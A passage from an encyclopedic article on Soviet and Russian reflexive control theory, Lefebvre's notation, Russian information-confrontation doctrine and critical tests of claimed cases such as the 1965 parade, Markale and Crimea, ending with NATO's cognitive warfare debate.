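# Reflexive Control and Information Confrontation: Soviet and Russian Doctrine and Its Comparison with Cognitive Warfare

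## Lefebvre's theory and Soviet military deception, 1960s to 1991

Reflexive control is a Soviet theory of how to steer an opponent's decisions. Vladimir Lefebvre, a mathematical psychologist, began developing it in the early 1960s while working for the Soviet Ministry of Defence, and Russian military writers still use the term. Many of them now treat it as one instrument of information confrontation (*informatsionnoye protivoborstvo*), the Russian term for a contest over information in both peace and war. Information confrontation has an information-technical part, which targets systems and data, and an information-psychological part, which targets minds and morale. Western analysts often compare reflexive control and information confrontation with cognitive warfare, a term from NATO circles for activities meant to gain, keep and protect an advantage in how people think and decide.

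In reflexive control, one side gives its opponent prepared information, or some other stimulus, so that he voluntarily makes a decision that the first side chose in advance. *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective* (Chotikul, 1986) quotes Lefebvre's description of this as "transferring grounds for making decisions from one opponent to the other". The "grounds" are premises from which the opponent reasons his own way to the intended action, and they can be partly true. Ordinary lying aims to create a false belief, whereas reflexive control aims to produce an action and uses beliefs only as a means to it. *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory* (Thomas, 2019) describes the opponent as doing something for himself that he is in fact doing for the other side.

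Lefebvre defined reflexive control much more broadly than this. In the same passage he included provocations, intrigues, disguises and deceit in general. That breadth has caused trouble ever since, because a term that covers all deceit is no use for distinguishing one kind of operation from another.

### Lefebvre at the Ministry of Defence

Soviet ideologists at first rejected cybernetics, the science of control in complex systems, as a reactionary pseudoscience. By 1956 the need for better technology and fewer costly decision errors had changed the official view. Chotikul suspects that the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby helped by calling game theory and cybernetics the foundations of "the theory of How to Get Your Own Way".

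Lefebvre, born in Leningrad in 1936, worked at the First Computer Center of the Ministry of Defence, in a sub-unit under a Colonel Tkachenko that wrote algorithms for automation. The centre sought ways to optimise decisions, and his colleagues used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In 1963, by Chotikul's account, Lefebvre instead proposed a modelling system with three units: one to simulate his own side's decisions, one to simulate the adversary's, and one to decide. His colleagues objected that a sound decision must guarantee its result whatever the adversary does. Lefebvre answered with the idea of reflexive control. An adversary bases his decisions on information about the battlefield and the troops on both sides, so an opponent who shapes that information can lead him to a decision that looks optimal to him but serves the opponent.

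In 1964 Lefebvre added a notation for pictures of pictures. Write Π for a picture of the situation and add a letter for the person who holds it. Πy is then Y's picture, and Πyx is Y's picture as X imagines it. X passes false information to Y when he turns the second into the first:

Πyx → Πy

X has worked out a picture that he wants Y to have, and Y now has it. A decision, P, can be written the same way. When X transfers a ready-made decision to Y, the notation is Pyx → Py. Longer strings of letters stand for pictures with more layers of belief, such as what X believes Y believes about X's view of the ground. The notation let researchers write in one line an exchange that would take a paragraph in ordinary language. It did not help them with the hard part, finding out what Y's picture actually was.

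Chotikul writes that experiments then proved the worth of the ideas, but she does not say there what the experimenters measured. She also reports that the researchers were surprised to find reflexive control could work without feedback on how the opponent was responding. Feedback helped to correct mistakes, but the controller could do without it where it was too hard or expensive to get.

It is harder to establish how widely the theory spread within the Soviet state. Lefebvre told Chotikul that the subject became secret shortly after a KGB man named Panov wrote a classified report on his work in 1968, and she passes on a rumour that the KGB set up its own laboratory. Published books provide firmer evidence. K. V. Tarakanov's *Mathematics and Armed Conflict* (1974) defined reflexive control as giving the enemy reasons from which he can logically infer a decision that the other side has predetermined.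 In 1976 V. V. Druzhinin, a colonel-general of the General Staff, and his co-author D. S. Kontorov discussed the subject in a book on military systems engineering. Chotikul concluded from such works that Soviet officers knew the topic well. However, Thomas (2004), in *Russia’s Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*, reports that when Major General M. D. Ionov began writing about it in the 1970s, nobody was inclined to listen, and he had to write about "control of the enemy" instead because no Soviet military encyclopedia listed the term. Senior officers had clearly published on the theory by 1976, but these books do not establish that it guided operations.

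Reflexive thinking also had civilian uses. Rindzevičiūtė's *The future as an intellectual technology in the Soviet Union* describes how the philosopher Georgii Shchedrovitskii and his Moscow methodological circle took up reflexivity in the 1960s and, by the late 1970s, were teaching a version of it to Soviet managers through organisational games.

Lefebvre left for the United States in 1974 and became a professor at the University of California, Irvine. His emigration left American readers of the 1980s in an awkward position, because their best source on the importance of reflexive control was the man who had invented it. At Irvine, his interests moved away from military deception. His *Algebra of Conscience* (1982) argued that the West and the Soviet Union had different ethical systems: in the Western system a good end does not justify a bad means, and in the Soviet system it does. Umpleby,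 an admirer, credits this theory in *Vladimir Lefebvre’s Theory of Two Systems of Ethical Cognition* with preventing misunderstandings between Washington and Moscow as the Soviet Union collapsed. Lefebvre later developed a cosmology of intelligent plasma structures, which Miroshnichenko (2022), in *The Algebra of Cosmic Intelligence*, interprets as a late branch of cybernetics. He died in 2020.

### Degrees of reflex

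Lefebvre used the term "rank of reflection", and later Russian writers "degree of reflex", for how many layers deep one side models the other's reasoning about it. Colonel S. Leonenko explained this most clearly in a 1995 article, which Thomas summarises. If side A acts without regard to B's behaviour, A's degree is 0. If A models B but assumes that B is not taking A into account, A's degree is 1. If B also has a degree of 1 and A allows for that, A's degree is 2, and so on.

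In an invented example, A must cross a mountain range by the north or south pass, and B has only enough troops to guard one. B always guards the north out of habit. A has a degree of 0 if he never thinks about B, and a degree of 1 if he notices the habit and goes south. If B then starts to follow A's tracks and guards whichever pass they lead to, assuming they are genuine, B has a degree of 1. If A understands this, lays false tracks to the north and goes south, his degree is 2, and he is practising reflexive control.

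What is the trick worth? If both sides simply choose at random, A gets through half the time. Say the false tracks make B guard the north with probability 0.8. A, going south, then succeeds with probability 0.8. But if B sees through the tracks and reverses his choice, he guards the south with probability 0.8 and A's chance falls to 0.2. Let d be the probability that B sees through them. A's overall chance is

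0.8(1 − d) + 0.2d = 0.8 − 0.6d

which is better than one half only when d is below one half. So the plant pays only if B detects it less than half the time, and an opponent who detects it more often than that has turned A's own effort into a warning.

Both Lefebvre and Leonenko held that the side with the higher degree has the advantage. The example suggests, however, that A needs a correct estimate of B more than a deep one. If A believes B has seen through the tracks when B has been fooled by them, A will cross by the north, where B is waiting four times out of five. Chotikul warns against underestimating an enemy's rank, but overestimating it can do just as much harm.

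The two passes also show what separated Lefebvre from his colleagues. Game theory as they used it takes the game as given (the passes, the stakes, the choices open to each side) and looks for the choice with the best guaranteed result. Here that choice is a coin toss. If B ignores every track and tosses a coin, A gets through half the time whatever he plants. Reflexive control tries to alter B's picture of the game so that he never thinks of tossing the coin. It can also work on what B believes he stands to gain or lose, which is where de Goeij (2023), in *Reflexive Control*, places the emphasis: the controller changes the other side's perceptions of its own utilities. Lefebvre drew a related line in *Sketch of Reflexive Game Theory* (1998), where he wrote that his theory aimed to predict the choices people really make and classical game theory the optimal ones. (Game theorists have since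 built models with private information and false signals, so the contrast is sharpest with the game theory of the early 1960s.)

Whether B believes the tracks depends on his "filter", Leonenko's term for the concepts, knowledge, habits and experience a commander uses to sort true and useful information from the rest. If B's scouts have never met a false trail, that is a weak point in his filter. In Leonenko's account, the chief task of reflexive control is to find and exploit such weak points. Reflexive control therefore requires close study of the opponent, down to the biographies and habits of individual commanders.

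### Maskirovka, the older practice

Russian armies practiced deception long before anyone used indices to describe it. Maskirovka is the Russian military practice of concealment, decoys, feints and disinformation, and Thomas dates a Russian army school for it to 1904. The school closed in 1929, but its manuals shaped later teaching. In the doctrine Chotikul describes, deception should be natural, varied and continuous, and above all it should fit what the enemy already assumes.

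The Red Army used deception heavily in the Second World War. In September 1941, according to *Decoy Warfare Lessons and Implication from the War in Ukraine*, the Chief of the General Staff issued detailed instructions on using decoys to mislead the Germans approaching Moscow, and the 43rd Army set out mock artillery batteries, fake concentrations of tanks, false trenches and mannequins. The best-known case preceded Operation Bagration, the June 1944 offensive that destroyed Germany's Army Group Centre in Belorussia. German commanders expected the main summer attack farther south, in Ukraine. Soviet planners reinforced that expectation by simulating a build-up in the south while hiding the real one, and much of the German armour was in the wrong place when the offensive began.

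Bagration looks a good deal like reflexive control, but much other maskirovka does not. When the Soviet Union shipped missiles to Cuba in 1962, the General Staff named the operation Anadyr, after a river in the far north-east of the country. The CIA's *Soviet Deception Cuban Missile* recounts that the troops were told only that they were going to a cold region, and missile engineers were told that they were taking missiles to the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. The cover story kept lower-level Soviet commanders and Western spies ignorant of the destination. It was meant to keep Washington from acting for as long as possible, which concealment alone can achieve, whereas reflexive control needs the opponent to draw a conclusion and act on it.

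Reflexive control uses the methods of maskirovka, or Soviet military deception. Druzhinin and Kontorov listed four main types of reflexive control: camouflage, disinformation, demonstration (displaying a readiness to act) and stimulation (conveying information that prompts a chosen action). Soviet officers had practised all of these in some form for decades. Lefebvre added the requirement that the planner start from the decision he wants the opponent to make and work backwards through the opponent's reasoning.

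### The missiles on Red Square

Western writers on reflexive control often cite the Moscow parade of 9 May 1965 as their Cold War example. The Soviet government marked the twentieth anniversary of victory over Germany by driving missiles through Red Square in front of foreign military attachés. The Independent's *Moscow paraded dummy missiles* (1998) relayed a report that year in the Russian weekly *Vlast* that several of them were dummies, including the GR-1, or Global Missile, and that two mobile ballistic missiles in the parade had failed their test launches. One of the magazine's writers, a former missile engineer, had worked on a support to stop a fake missile from bouncing on the paving stones.

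The record of the missile programme supports the central point. Air Power Australia's *Sov FOBS Program* reports that the GR-1 project ran from 1962 to 1964 without a test launch. Western analysts nevertheless believed that the missile was in service, and NATO designated it the SS-10 Scrag. The attachés were watching closely. RussianSpaceWeb's *The RT-2 (8K98) intercontinental ballistic missile* describes their shock that day at a missile that apparently burned solid fuel, shortly after US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had assured the public that the Soviet Union had no long-range missile of that type.

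Thomas interprets the story as an example of reflexive control. Drawing on a 1999 Moscow newspaper article, he writes that Soviet planners knew the attachés came to every parade and would report in detail. He adds that the planners prepared further disinformation so that Western intelligence would find supporting proof, and that they wanted foreign scientists to waste effort pursuing a technology that did not exist. If all of this is right, the planners had a good model of how Western intelligence worked.

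The effect on Western decisions is much less certain. *Vlast* claimed that the GR-1 prompted the United States to build an anti-missile system worth billions of dollars, but American work on missile defence was already years old in 1965. It is also unclear whether the Soviet leadership wanted that result. The magazine also suggested a simpler motive, bluff. When Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his country was turning out missiles "like sausage", it had four intercontinental missiles on duty against sixty American ones. A weak side may exaggerate its strength to deter an opponent, but may provoke an arms race instead. Thomas applied the label "reflexive control" four decades later. No document from the planners ties the parade to Lefebvre, whose group was still working out its main concepts in 1965.

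### Two American readings of the 1980s

Clifford Reid, an American analyst working only from Soviet sources, sorted the theory into ten mechanisms in a chapter of *Soviet Strategic Deception* (1987). The table follows Thomas's summary of these mechanisms and groups them by what the controller is trying to shape. The examples of the threat, the feigned weakness and the basketball feint come from Thomas's summary, while the other two are illustrations.

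| What the controller shapes | Mechanisms on Reid's list | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's picture of the situation | Give him a false or incomplete image of the situation; give him a false or partly true image of how the controller sees it | False tracks towards the north pass |
| The opponent's goal | Create a goal for him; create one by means of a false picture; let him deduce one from the controller's apparent view of the situation | A threat to which he must rationally respond; feigned weakness |
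| The opponent's idea of the controller | Give him a false image of the controller's goal; give him a false image of the controller's doctrine | A basketball player's feint |
| The contest itself | Control a two-sided engagement as a third party; control an opponent who is using reflexive control himself; control an opponent whose doctrine is game theory | Pretending to believe his false tracks, so that he relies on them |

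Thomas remarks that the mechanisms in the upper three rows are essentially principles of deception, and any staff college could have taught them without Lefebvre's theory. Lefebvre's distinctive contribution is in the bottom row, where the controller exploits how the opponent reasons about being controlled.

Diane Chotikul's study appeared in 1986, a year before Reid's chapter. She wrote it at the US Naval Postgraduate School for a military test force concerned with disrupting enemy command and communications. Her sources were open literature and interviews with two Soviet émigrés. She complained that earlier work had dealt with the mathematics and military uses of reflexive control but neglected the culture behind them. Her own account covered peasant obedience, the tight swaddling of Russian infants, Marxist theories of how the mind reflects the world, and *vranyo*, a Russian word for untruths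 with some grounding in reality.

The study remains valuable as a record of Lefebvre's work in the 1960s. Its cultural argument is much weaker, and Chotikul conceded that it was impossible to validate scientifically her claims that reflexive control ran through all of Soviet history and was integral to Soviet decision-making. Some of the evidence is thin even for an exploratory paper. Lefebvre told her, for instance, that American society had a rank of reflection of zero and Soviet society a rank of one, but these ranks were only an émigré's impression. She also stretched the term to cover the Soviet regime's hold over its own citizens, such as their belief that communism was inevitable. She closed by arguing that Mikhail Gorbachev's reassuring manner was no reason to relax, since the appearance of harmlessness is a principal element of reflexive control. No evidence could overturn this argument,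 because an analyst who accepts it will see both hostility and friendliness as reflexive control.

Chotikul recorded a distinction between constructive and destructive reflexive control. Constructive control leads the enemy to make a particular decision that suits the controller. Destructive control paralyses or wrecks the enemy's decision-making, whatever he then decides. Only constructive control fits the definition of reflexive control as leading an opponent to a decision chosen in advance.

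### Four conditions for a case

Taken at its word, that definition lets an analyst test a supposed case. Four things have to be present:

1. A known decision-maker, meaning a person or body with the power to take the decision in question.
2. A model of his filter, so that the controller has some basis for predicting what he will believe and what he will do about it.
3. A decision fixed in advance, which the controller wanted before the operation began.
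4. Information that leads the decision-maker to that decision by his own reasoning.

An outside observer can usually find the information the target received, but the decision the controller fixed in advance is much harder to establish. The proof lies in the controller's plans, and without them it is easy to claim that whatever the target did was intended. In the case of the Red Square parade, the dummies and the attachés are well documented, but the decision Moscow wanted from Washington has to be guessed. The evidence for Bagration is better. The German high command had to decide where to put its armour, Soviet planners wanted it in the south, and they built their deception on what the Germans already expected. They did so about twenty years before Lefebvre developed his theory, so even a case that meets all four conditions does not prove that anyone was applying it.

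## Information confrontation in Russian doctrine, 1991 to 2021

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian officers wrote more openly about reflexive control and linked it to a newer subject, information war. Major General Ionov, who had once had to call his topic "control of the enemy", published articles on reflexive control by name in 1994 and 1995. Colonel S. A. Komov applied Ionov's ideas to information warfare in 1997. Thomas considers Komov perhaps the most prolific Russian military writer on that subject in the 1990s. The theory had some official standing by 2001, when the journal *Reflexive Processes and Control* first appeared. Its editorial council included a member of the government communications agency, the deputy head of the Security Council's information security committee, two Americans and a Canadian.

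### Ionov, Komov and Leonenko

In a 1995 article in the journal *Military Thought*, Ionov described four methods of controlling an enemy commander. Thomas presents them as a checklist:

1. Power pressure: threaten or hurt the enemy through ultimatums, weapons tests, higher alert levels or limited strikes. A state can also hand authority to an irresponsible person, so that the enemy fears an irrational act.
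2. False information about the situation: look weak where you are strong, build mock installations where you are weak, "lose" critical documents, or leave an encircled enemy a way out.
3. Influence on the enemy's decision algorithm, the routine by which he turns information into orders: publish a deliberately distorted doctrine, feed him false background data, or strike key people in his control system.
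4. Altered decision time: start fighting unexpectedly, or pass him information about a similar past conflict so that he thinks he recognises the situation and decides in haste.

The second and third methods are close to Lefebvre's idea. Power pressure is different, because a commander who receives an ultimatum knows who is pressing him and why. He still chooses, but under coercion. Ionov's examples of harsh pressure, published in a naval journal the same year, included deliberate cruelty to civilians and prisoners of war. If coercion counts as reflexive control, the term covers almost anything a state does to an enemy short of destroying him.

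Ionov also acknowledged the risk that the enemy might discover the scheme and begin counter-measures. Better reconnaissance made discovery more likely. In 1999, Captain First Rank F. Chausov proposed measuring this risk as the difference between an action's guaranteed effectiveness and its situational effectiveness. Guaranteed effectiveness is the least the action will achieve whatever the enemy does, and situational effectiveness is what the commander projects for the case he expects.

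In the earlier example of the two mountain passes, a coin toss gives side A an even chance of success whatever B does, so the gap is zero. If A lays false tracks to the north and goes south, it has a 0.8 probability of success but no guarantee, because B may guard the south. The gap is therefore 0.8. Lefebvre's colleagues had insisted on a guaranteed result in the 1960s, and Chausov's measure quantifies what a commander gives up by ignoring that requirement.

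Komov renamed reflexive control the "intellectual" methods of information warfare. Some of his methods aim at a particular decision. "Distraction" creates a real or imaginary threat to the enemy's flank or rear to make him reconsider his line of advance. "Pacification" convinces him that preparations for an offensive are a routine exercise, and "division" persuades him to act against his own coalition's interests. Other methods do not aim at a particular decision. "Overload" sends the enemy a large volume of conflicting messages, which is destructive reflexive control in Chotikul's sense. "Pressure" discredits a government before its own people, so its target is a population rather than a military commander.

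Colonel Leonenko, whose account of the filter and of degrees of reflex appeared in 1995, argued that computers made reflexive control harder, because an opponent who can process data and calculate options quickly is more likely to see through a deception. But a computer lacks human intuition and may accept a pattern that an experienced officer would find suspicious. Leonenko concluded that armies now had to act against reconnaissance equipment and weapons guidance systems as well as people. Thomas gives the example of Kosovo in 1999, where NATO fired at Yugoslav decoys that had fooled its sensors.

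### The Strategic Defense Initiative as reflexive control

Some Russian writers believed that the most successful reflexive control of the Cold War had been used against their own country. They thought the United States had used the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to defend against ballistic missiles that President Ronald Reagan announced in 1983, to draw the Soviet Union into a technological race that exhausted its economy. Major General N. I. Turko, who taught at the General Staff Academy, thought that American information weapons had done more to defeat the Soviet Union than any other weapon. In 1996 he and a colleague warned that an opponent's reflexive control could be more dangerous than direct armed force. Thomas reports that some Russians wondered whether the concept of information warfare was itself an American ploy to make Russia spend money on technology beyond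 its reach.

The SDI story has the same gap as the story of the 1965 parade. It assumes that the United States planned to make the Soviet leadership overspend, but the Russian writers whom Thomas cites infer that plan from the result. Reagan's government could also have wanted SDI for its stated purpose. The belief is better evidence of how Russian officers explained defeat than of American intent, and it helps explain the defensive tone of later doctrines. It is also hard to reconcile with Thomas's 2019 remark that reflexive control is "strictly a Russian concept". The term and the literature on it are Russian, but any state can give an opponent information meant to shape its decisions.

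### What information confrontation means

Russian definitions of information confrontation vary considerably. RAND's *Rivalry in the Information Sphere* (2022) examines several definitions and types of confrontation and concludes that Russia sees itself as in constant confrontation with the West. The analyst Denys Kolesnyk finds no official state definition beyond an entry in the Defence Ministry's encyclopaedic dictionary.

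Pynnöniemi's *Information-psychological warfare in Russian security strategy* analyses one of the broadest definitions of information confrontation, from a 2011 Russian dictionary of information-psychological operations. The dictionary defines it as rivalry between social systems for control of strategic resources, in which the winner gains an advantage it needs for further development and the others lose that chance. A Russian journal article, *Information Warfare in a Multipolar World*, defines it more narrowly as active operations in the information domain, offensive or defensive, that use information as a resource or instrument for strategic ends.

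Neither definition depends on a state of war. *Electrons, Underwater Cables, Satellites, and Creative Thought* (Thomas, 2019) summarises a 2013 article in which General-Major Vladimir Slipchenko wrote that such confrontations would be continuous and planetary in scale. He thought their main goal was to maintain one's own information security and reduce the opponent's.

The division of information confrontation into an information-technical and an information-psychological half dates to at least the 1990s. Many operations combine the two, for example when hackers steal documents and publish them to discredit a politician. Some Russian writers define the psychological half very broadly. In 2017, Vladimir Novikov, a professor at a Russian military academy, counted hypnosis, flash mobs, virtual money and the Tamagotchi game among information-psychological weapons.

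Western sources also differ in what they mean by information confrontation. Kucharski (2019), in *Information Confrontation in Great Power Competition*, follows the US Defense Intelligence Agency in including diplomatic and economic measures. CNA (2021) uses the term mainly for technical activities such as cyberattacks and espionage. The NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, treats cyber operations as one subset of information confrontation.

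The usual English translation, "information warfare", also misses the defensive sense of *protivoborstvo*, which is closer to "counter-struggle" and presents Russia as the side under attack. Pynnöniemi observes that Russian authors write at length about Western information operations but seldom about Russia's own. Their texts are therefore a good source on what these writers feared, but they give little reliable evidence of what Russian operators did.

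Reflexive control is one method of information confrontation. Thomas's paper on the information environment gives the clearest account of the relationship, separating two ways to gain an advantage. One is to interrupt the opponent's flow of information by cutting cables, jamming radios or disabling satellites. The other, which includes reflexive control, is to construct a flow of information for him to consume. Cutting a cable is a form of information confrontation that doesn't require the opponent to decide anything. A technical attack can still serve reflexive control if it plants false data that a commander then acts on.

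### The official texts

Russia adopted a law on information security in 1995, and President Vladimir Putin approved the first Information Security Doctrine in September 2000. The doctrine dealt with protection and listed other states' concepts of information war among the external threats. According to Thomas, many Russian scientists regarded such a doctrine as one of the most important defences against an enemy's reflexive control. Turko and his colleague had linked reflexive control to information security four years earlier, when they called disinformation aimed at public opinion or decision-makers the most significant threat to information security.

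These fears grew after the "colour revolutions", in which mass protests brought down Georgia's government in 2003 and overturned an election result in Ukraine in 2004. Russian officials and academics came to describe such protests as a Western technology for overthrowing governments. The 2014 Military Doctrine warned that military dangers were moving into the information space and inside Russia. In December 2016 Putin approved a new Information Security Doctrine, which called for the state to neutralise information that undermined patriotic traditions or eroded "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". By then the official concept of security covered citizens' beliefs about their history as well as the safety of networks.

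The Defence Ministry's 2011 "Conceptual Views", on the armed forces' activities in the information space, is the text that matters most for reflexive control. It defines information war as a confrontation between states that includes damaging information systems, undermining political, economic and social systems, and conducting mass psychological campaigns to destabilise a society. The last element of the definition is "forcing a State to make decisions in the interests of their opponents".

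Thomas calls this line a somewhat hidden definition of reflexive control and sees no difference between it and the definition Tarakanov published in 1974. The two are similar, and Pynnöniemi also uses reflexive control to explain the line. But in Tarakanov's definition the enemy reaches the decision through his own reasoning, whereas the ministry's wording would also cover a state that gives in to a blackout or a threat. The two definitions match only if Ionov's power pressure counts as reflexive control.

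The origin of the wording weakens the "hidden" part of the claim. Pynnöniemi traces the wording to a 2009 agreement on self-protection among the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, then made up of Russia, China and four Central Asian states. The ministry adopted a definition that several governments had already signed.

### Testing Thomas's evidence

Timothy Thomas, who spent many years studying Russian military thought for the US Army, did more than anyone to bring reflexive control to English-speaking readers. His 2004 article covers the theorists of the 1990s, and his 2019 paper for US European Command collects about twenty uses of the term from Russian journals and books. He argues that Russian planners consider reflexive control when they design operations, and that Western officers should always allow for it. The collection is invaluable for showing what Russian officers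 recommended, but Thomas needs cases to show that anyone followed the advice.

Thomas's most dramatic case is the siege of the Russian parliament in October 1993, when opponents of President Boris Yeltsin refused to leave the building, known as the White House. In his account, the police let demonstrators overrun one of their communications posts. The authorities then broadcast a staged conversation in which two Interior Ministry officers discussed storming the building and killing "the Chechen", meaning the parliament's speaker, Ruslan Khasbulatov. Within minutes, Khasbulatov and former vice-president Alexander Rutskoi came out on the balcony and urged the crowd to seize the Ostankino television station, which gave Yeltsin grounds to act against them.

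It is almost a textbook example, with named decision-makers and a message that played on their fears. But Thomas's note cites an Interior Ministry lieutenant who told him the story in Moscow in 1994. The word of a junior officer whose own service looks clever in the story is weak evidence that there was a plan. The message also fits the outcome badly, because men who expect an assault at any moment have good reason to keep their supporters close, and these two sent theirs across the city. Even if the broadcast took place, the planners may have wanted a different result and been lucky.

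The Sarajevo example is much weaker. On 28 August 1995 a mortar shell hit the Markale market and killed 43 people. Colonel Andrei Demurenko, a Russian officer serving with the UN force in the city, disputed reports that Serbs had fired the shell and thought someone had staged the incident to confuse decision-makers. In 2004 Thomas presented this as a memorable case of reflexive control "from a Russian perspective" and wrote that crater analysis and other evidence had cast doubt on who was responsible.

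UN investigators had reached the opposite conclusion. The UN Secretary-General's 1999 report, excerpted in Srebrenica Genocide Blog's *UN Report Serbs Responsible for 1995* (2005), records a confidential finding that the rounds came from Serb-held ground. In *Prosecutor v. Dragomir Milošević* (2007), the trial chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) found that the Bosnian Serb corps besieging Sarajevo, which Milošević commanded, had fired the Markale shell. Detektor's *29 godina zatvora za dvije godine terora nad Sarajlijama* (2009) reported that the appeal judges cleared him of planning and ordering the attack because he was in Belgrade for medical treatment and his deputy was giving the orders. They cleared him of a different shelling because nobody had established where those shells came from, but they did not give that reason for Markale.

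IWPR's *Milosevic Defence Tries to Raise Doubts About Sarajevo Massacre* reports that Demurenko, testifying for Milošević's defence, said the Serbs "could not have done it" but conceded that his inquiry had not determined who fired. At the later trial of the Bosnian Serb commander Ratko Mladić, he said the goal of his investigation was to "deny the lies" about Serb fire, according to Detektor's *Mladic Prosecutors Test Witness's Markale Claims* (2016). Thomas wrote after the Secretary-General's report but before the tribunal ruled. According to the tribunal's findings, the attack was not staged, so there was no reflexive control of the kind Demurenko described.

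The third example is an email that supporters of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny received in 2012, offering instructions for a rally against Putin. The attached document installed malware that overwrote their files and eventually crashed their computers. Thomas, who takes the episode from Andrei Soldatov and Irina Borogan's book *The Red Web*, believes the authorities sent the email. He treats it as reflexive control because the recipients opened the file for their own purposes but served those of the authorities. The email satisfies the bare definition, but so do every phishing message from an ordinary criminal and most confidence tricks, which leaves the label as broad as Lefebvre's original definition.

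Thomas also reads later events into earlier texts. He says V. L. Makhnin was writing "about the conflict in Ukraine" in 2013 when Makhnin explained how a "friendly" embrace could break an adversary's will. But Makhnin's article appeared in that year's first issue of *Military Thought*, about a year before Russia seized Crimea. Thomas himself applied the idea to President Petro Poroshenko's truce talks with Putin.

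### Crimea in 2014

In late February 2014, Russian soldiers without insignia seized key sites in Crimea while Moscow denied sending them, and Russia annexed the peninsula in March. Several Western analysts thought Russia used reflexive control in Ukraine that year. The Institute for the Study of War's *Putin's Information Warfare In Ukraine* argues that Moscow's great success was persuading the United States and its European allies to remain largely passive. The NATO Defense College's *Russia's Renewed Military* says that Russia combined reflexive control with the Soviet theory of deep operations, which called for strikes far behind an enemy's front. It calls the combined effect of elite troops and deception a "disguised blitzkrieg".

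These analysts rely on a match between Russian methods and Western behaviour. Russia did make the denials, and Western governments did not send troops. But those governments had strong reasons to avoid fighting a nuclear power over territory outside NATO, and might have made the same choice even if they had known exactly what was happening. An assessment on the site of NSI, an American consultancy, assumes that Russia used reflexive control in Ukraine but calls the results "mixed". It adds that the techniques would have failed against Western leaders determined to stop Russia. If so, the leaders' existing reluctance explains much of the outcome. To show reflexive control, an analyst would need evidence that the denials changed a decision and that Russian planners had counted on that change.

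The Russian scholars Konyshev and Parfenov (2019), in *Hybrid Wars*, call the large-scale information operations in Crimea a myth. They attribute the loss of the peninsula to Kyiv's alienation of its Russian population and the refusal of Ukrainian units to support the new government. They also call the change of power in Kyiv in February 2014 a coup and the government that followed illegitimate, which was Moscow's official position. They are arguing against the Western idea of hybrid war, a mixture of military and non-military means. Even if they are right that there were no large-scale information operations, a small deception aimed at a few decision-makers could still have been reflexive control.

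In *El Reflexive Control, entre la leyenda y la realidad*, Saíz Lasheras (2025) denies that reflexive control was used in Crimea. He argues that it is a mathematical tool, like game theory, and suits bounded problems. In his view, small initial differences in a crisis involving whole societies lead to very different results, so nobody could steer such a crisis to a chosen decision. He also points out that Russian authors writing about hybrid war do not mention Lefebvre's theory.

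Katri Pynnöniemi and Minna Jokela, whom Saíz Lasheras quotes, suggested in 2020 that this silence might itself be strategic deception, but admitted that the idea was hard to prove. He finds it far-fetched, and his view is more convincing, since a state that hid its theory from its own officers would mislead them too. His politics show, however, when he calls the Maidan uprising in Kyiv a *golpe de estado* (coup d'état) and NATO's 1999 campaign against Yugoslavia an aggression. He also describes reflexive control as a purely scientific tool, which does not fit well with the work of Ionov and Komov, who wrote for commanders and used hardly any mathematics.

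His argument is stronger when he quotes a 2018 study by Keir Giles and colleagues for Canada's defence research agency. They accepted that reflexive control exists but described it as complex, fragile and easy to counter once identified. They also warned that analysts can easily overestimate its success and so give Russian operations too much credit.

### The "Gerasimov doctrine" and the survival of the term

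In 2013 General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, published an article on modern conflict that drew on events in North Africa. Western writers later exaggerated it into a doctrine. The British analyst Mark Galeotti discussed the article on his blog in 2014 and put "Gerasimov doctrine" in the title to make it livelier. He warned in the post that it was not a doctrine, but commentators and officials soon took it for Russia's secret plan of war against the West. Galeotti retracted the phrase in 2018 and wrote that no such doctrine existed. In *Birth of a notion* he calls his choice of title "a serious error".

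Galeotti's alternative account counts against the view that reflexive control lies behind every Russian operation. He described a campaign with a broad aim, to distract, divide and demoralise, but no single organising principle. He attributed most of its operations to diplomats, spies, businessmen and others competing for the Kremlin's favour. Such people may do a lot of damage without having chosen in advance a particular decision they want the target to make.

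Reflexive control, unlike the "Gerasimov doctrine", is a Russian invention, and Russians went on using the name. Thomas cites articles on it from 2002 to 2017 in journals for the army, the navy and the Academy of Military Sciences. In 2018 *Military Thought* published a dictionary of military terms with entries for reflexive control, the reflexive approach and the "information packet", a specific message or signal sent to influence the enemy's decision.

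This is good evidence that Western analysts did not make the concept up and that it spread beyond mathematics departments, but it does not show that the concept guided operations. The dictionary's definitions date from 2011 to 2014, so they largely repeat evidence already available in the journals. They are also inconsistent: in one entry the enemy makes a decision that the controlling side has predetermined, while in another he makes "irrational decisions", which need not be any decision in particular.

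One article on Thomas's list suggests that practice lagged behind theory. In 2015 V. G. Kazakov and A. N. Kirishin proposed that the army create a dedicated force, with its own staff and equipment, to study opponents and advise commanders on reflexive control. They wrote as if the army still lacked such a force a year after Russia annexed Crimea, though a secret unit could have existed without their knowledge.

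## Western comparisons with NATO and Chinese concepts, 2020 to 2026

Since about 2020, Western analysts have increasingly described Russian methods as "cognitive warfare". *Defining Cognitive Warfare*, a review of the scholarly literature, traces the term to 1996 but finds that 94 per cent of the publications date from 2021 or later. In *Assessing “Cognitive Warfare”* (Irregular Warfare Initiative, 2025), Frank Hoffman, a retired US defence analyst, notes that Russian authors rarely write about the subject in those terms, and considers reflexive control their closest concept. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has its own concept, cognitive domain operations, which target perception, will and decision-making.

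### From the "Human Domain" to a NATO concept

The NATO debate began at Allied Command Transformation, the command in Norfolk, Virginia, that prepares the alliance for future wars. Its Innovation Hub started exploring cognitive warfare in 2020. François du Cluzel, the French officer who wrote the Hub's study, suggested that NATO add a "Human Domain" to its five domains of operations: land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. He described cognitive warfare as the use of technology to interfere with people's thinking, usually without their knowledge or consent. In his view, it differs from psychological operations because it changes how people think, rather than what they think.

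NATO has not adopted cognition as a sixth domain. *Cognitive Warfare*, a 2025 report by the alliance's Chief Scientist, states that it is not a recognised domain and calls it a dimension that cuts across the others. Some writers have missed this, such as Bērziņš (2023), who lists cognition in *The Cognitive Battlefield* among six domains "currently recognized by NATO" but cites a chapter whose title only asks whether it should be the sixth. *There Is No Need For A Cognitive Domain* argues that cognitive warfare is too closely intertwined with the existing domains to be a separate one.

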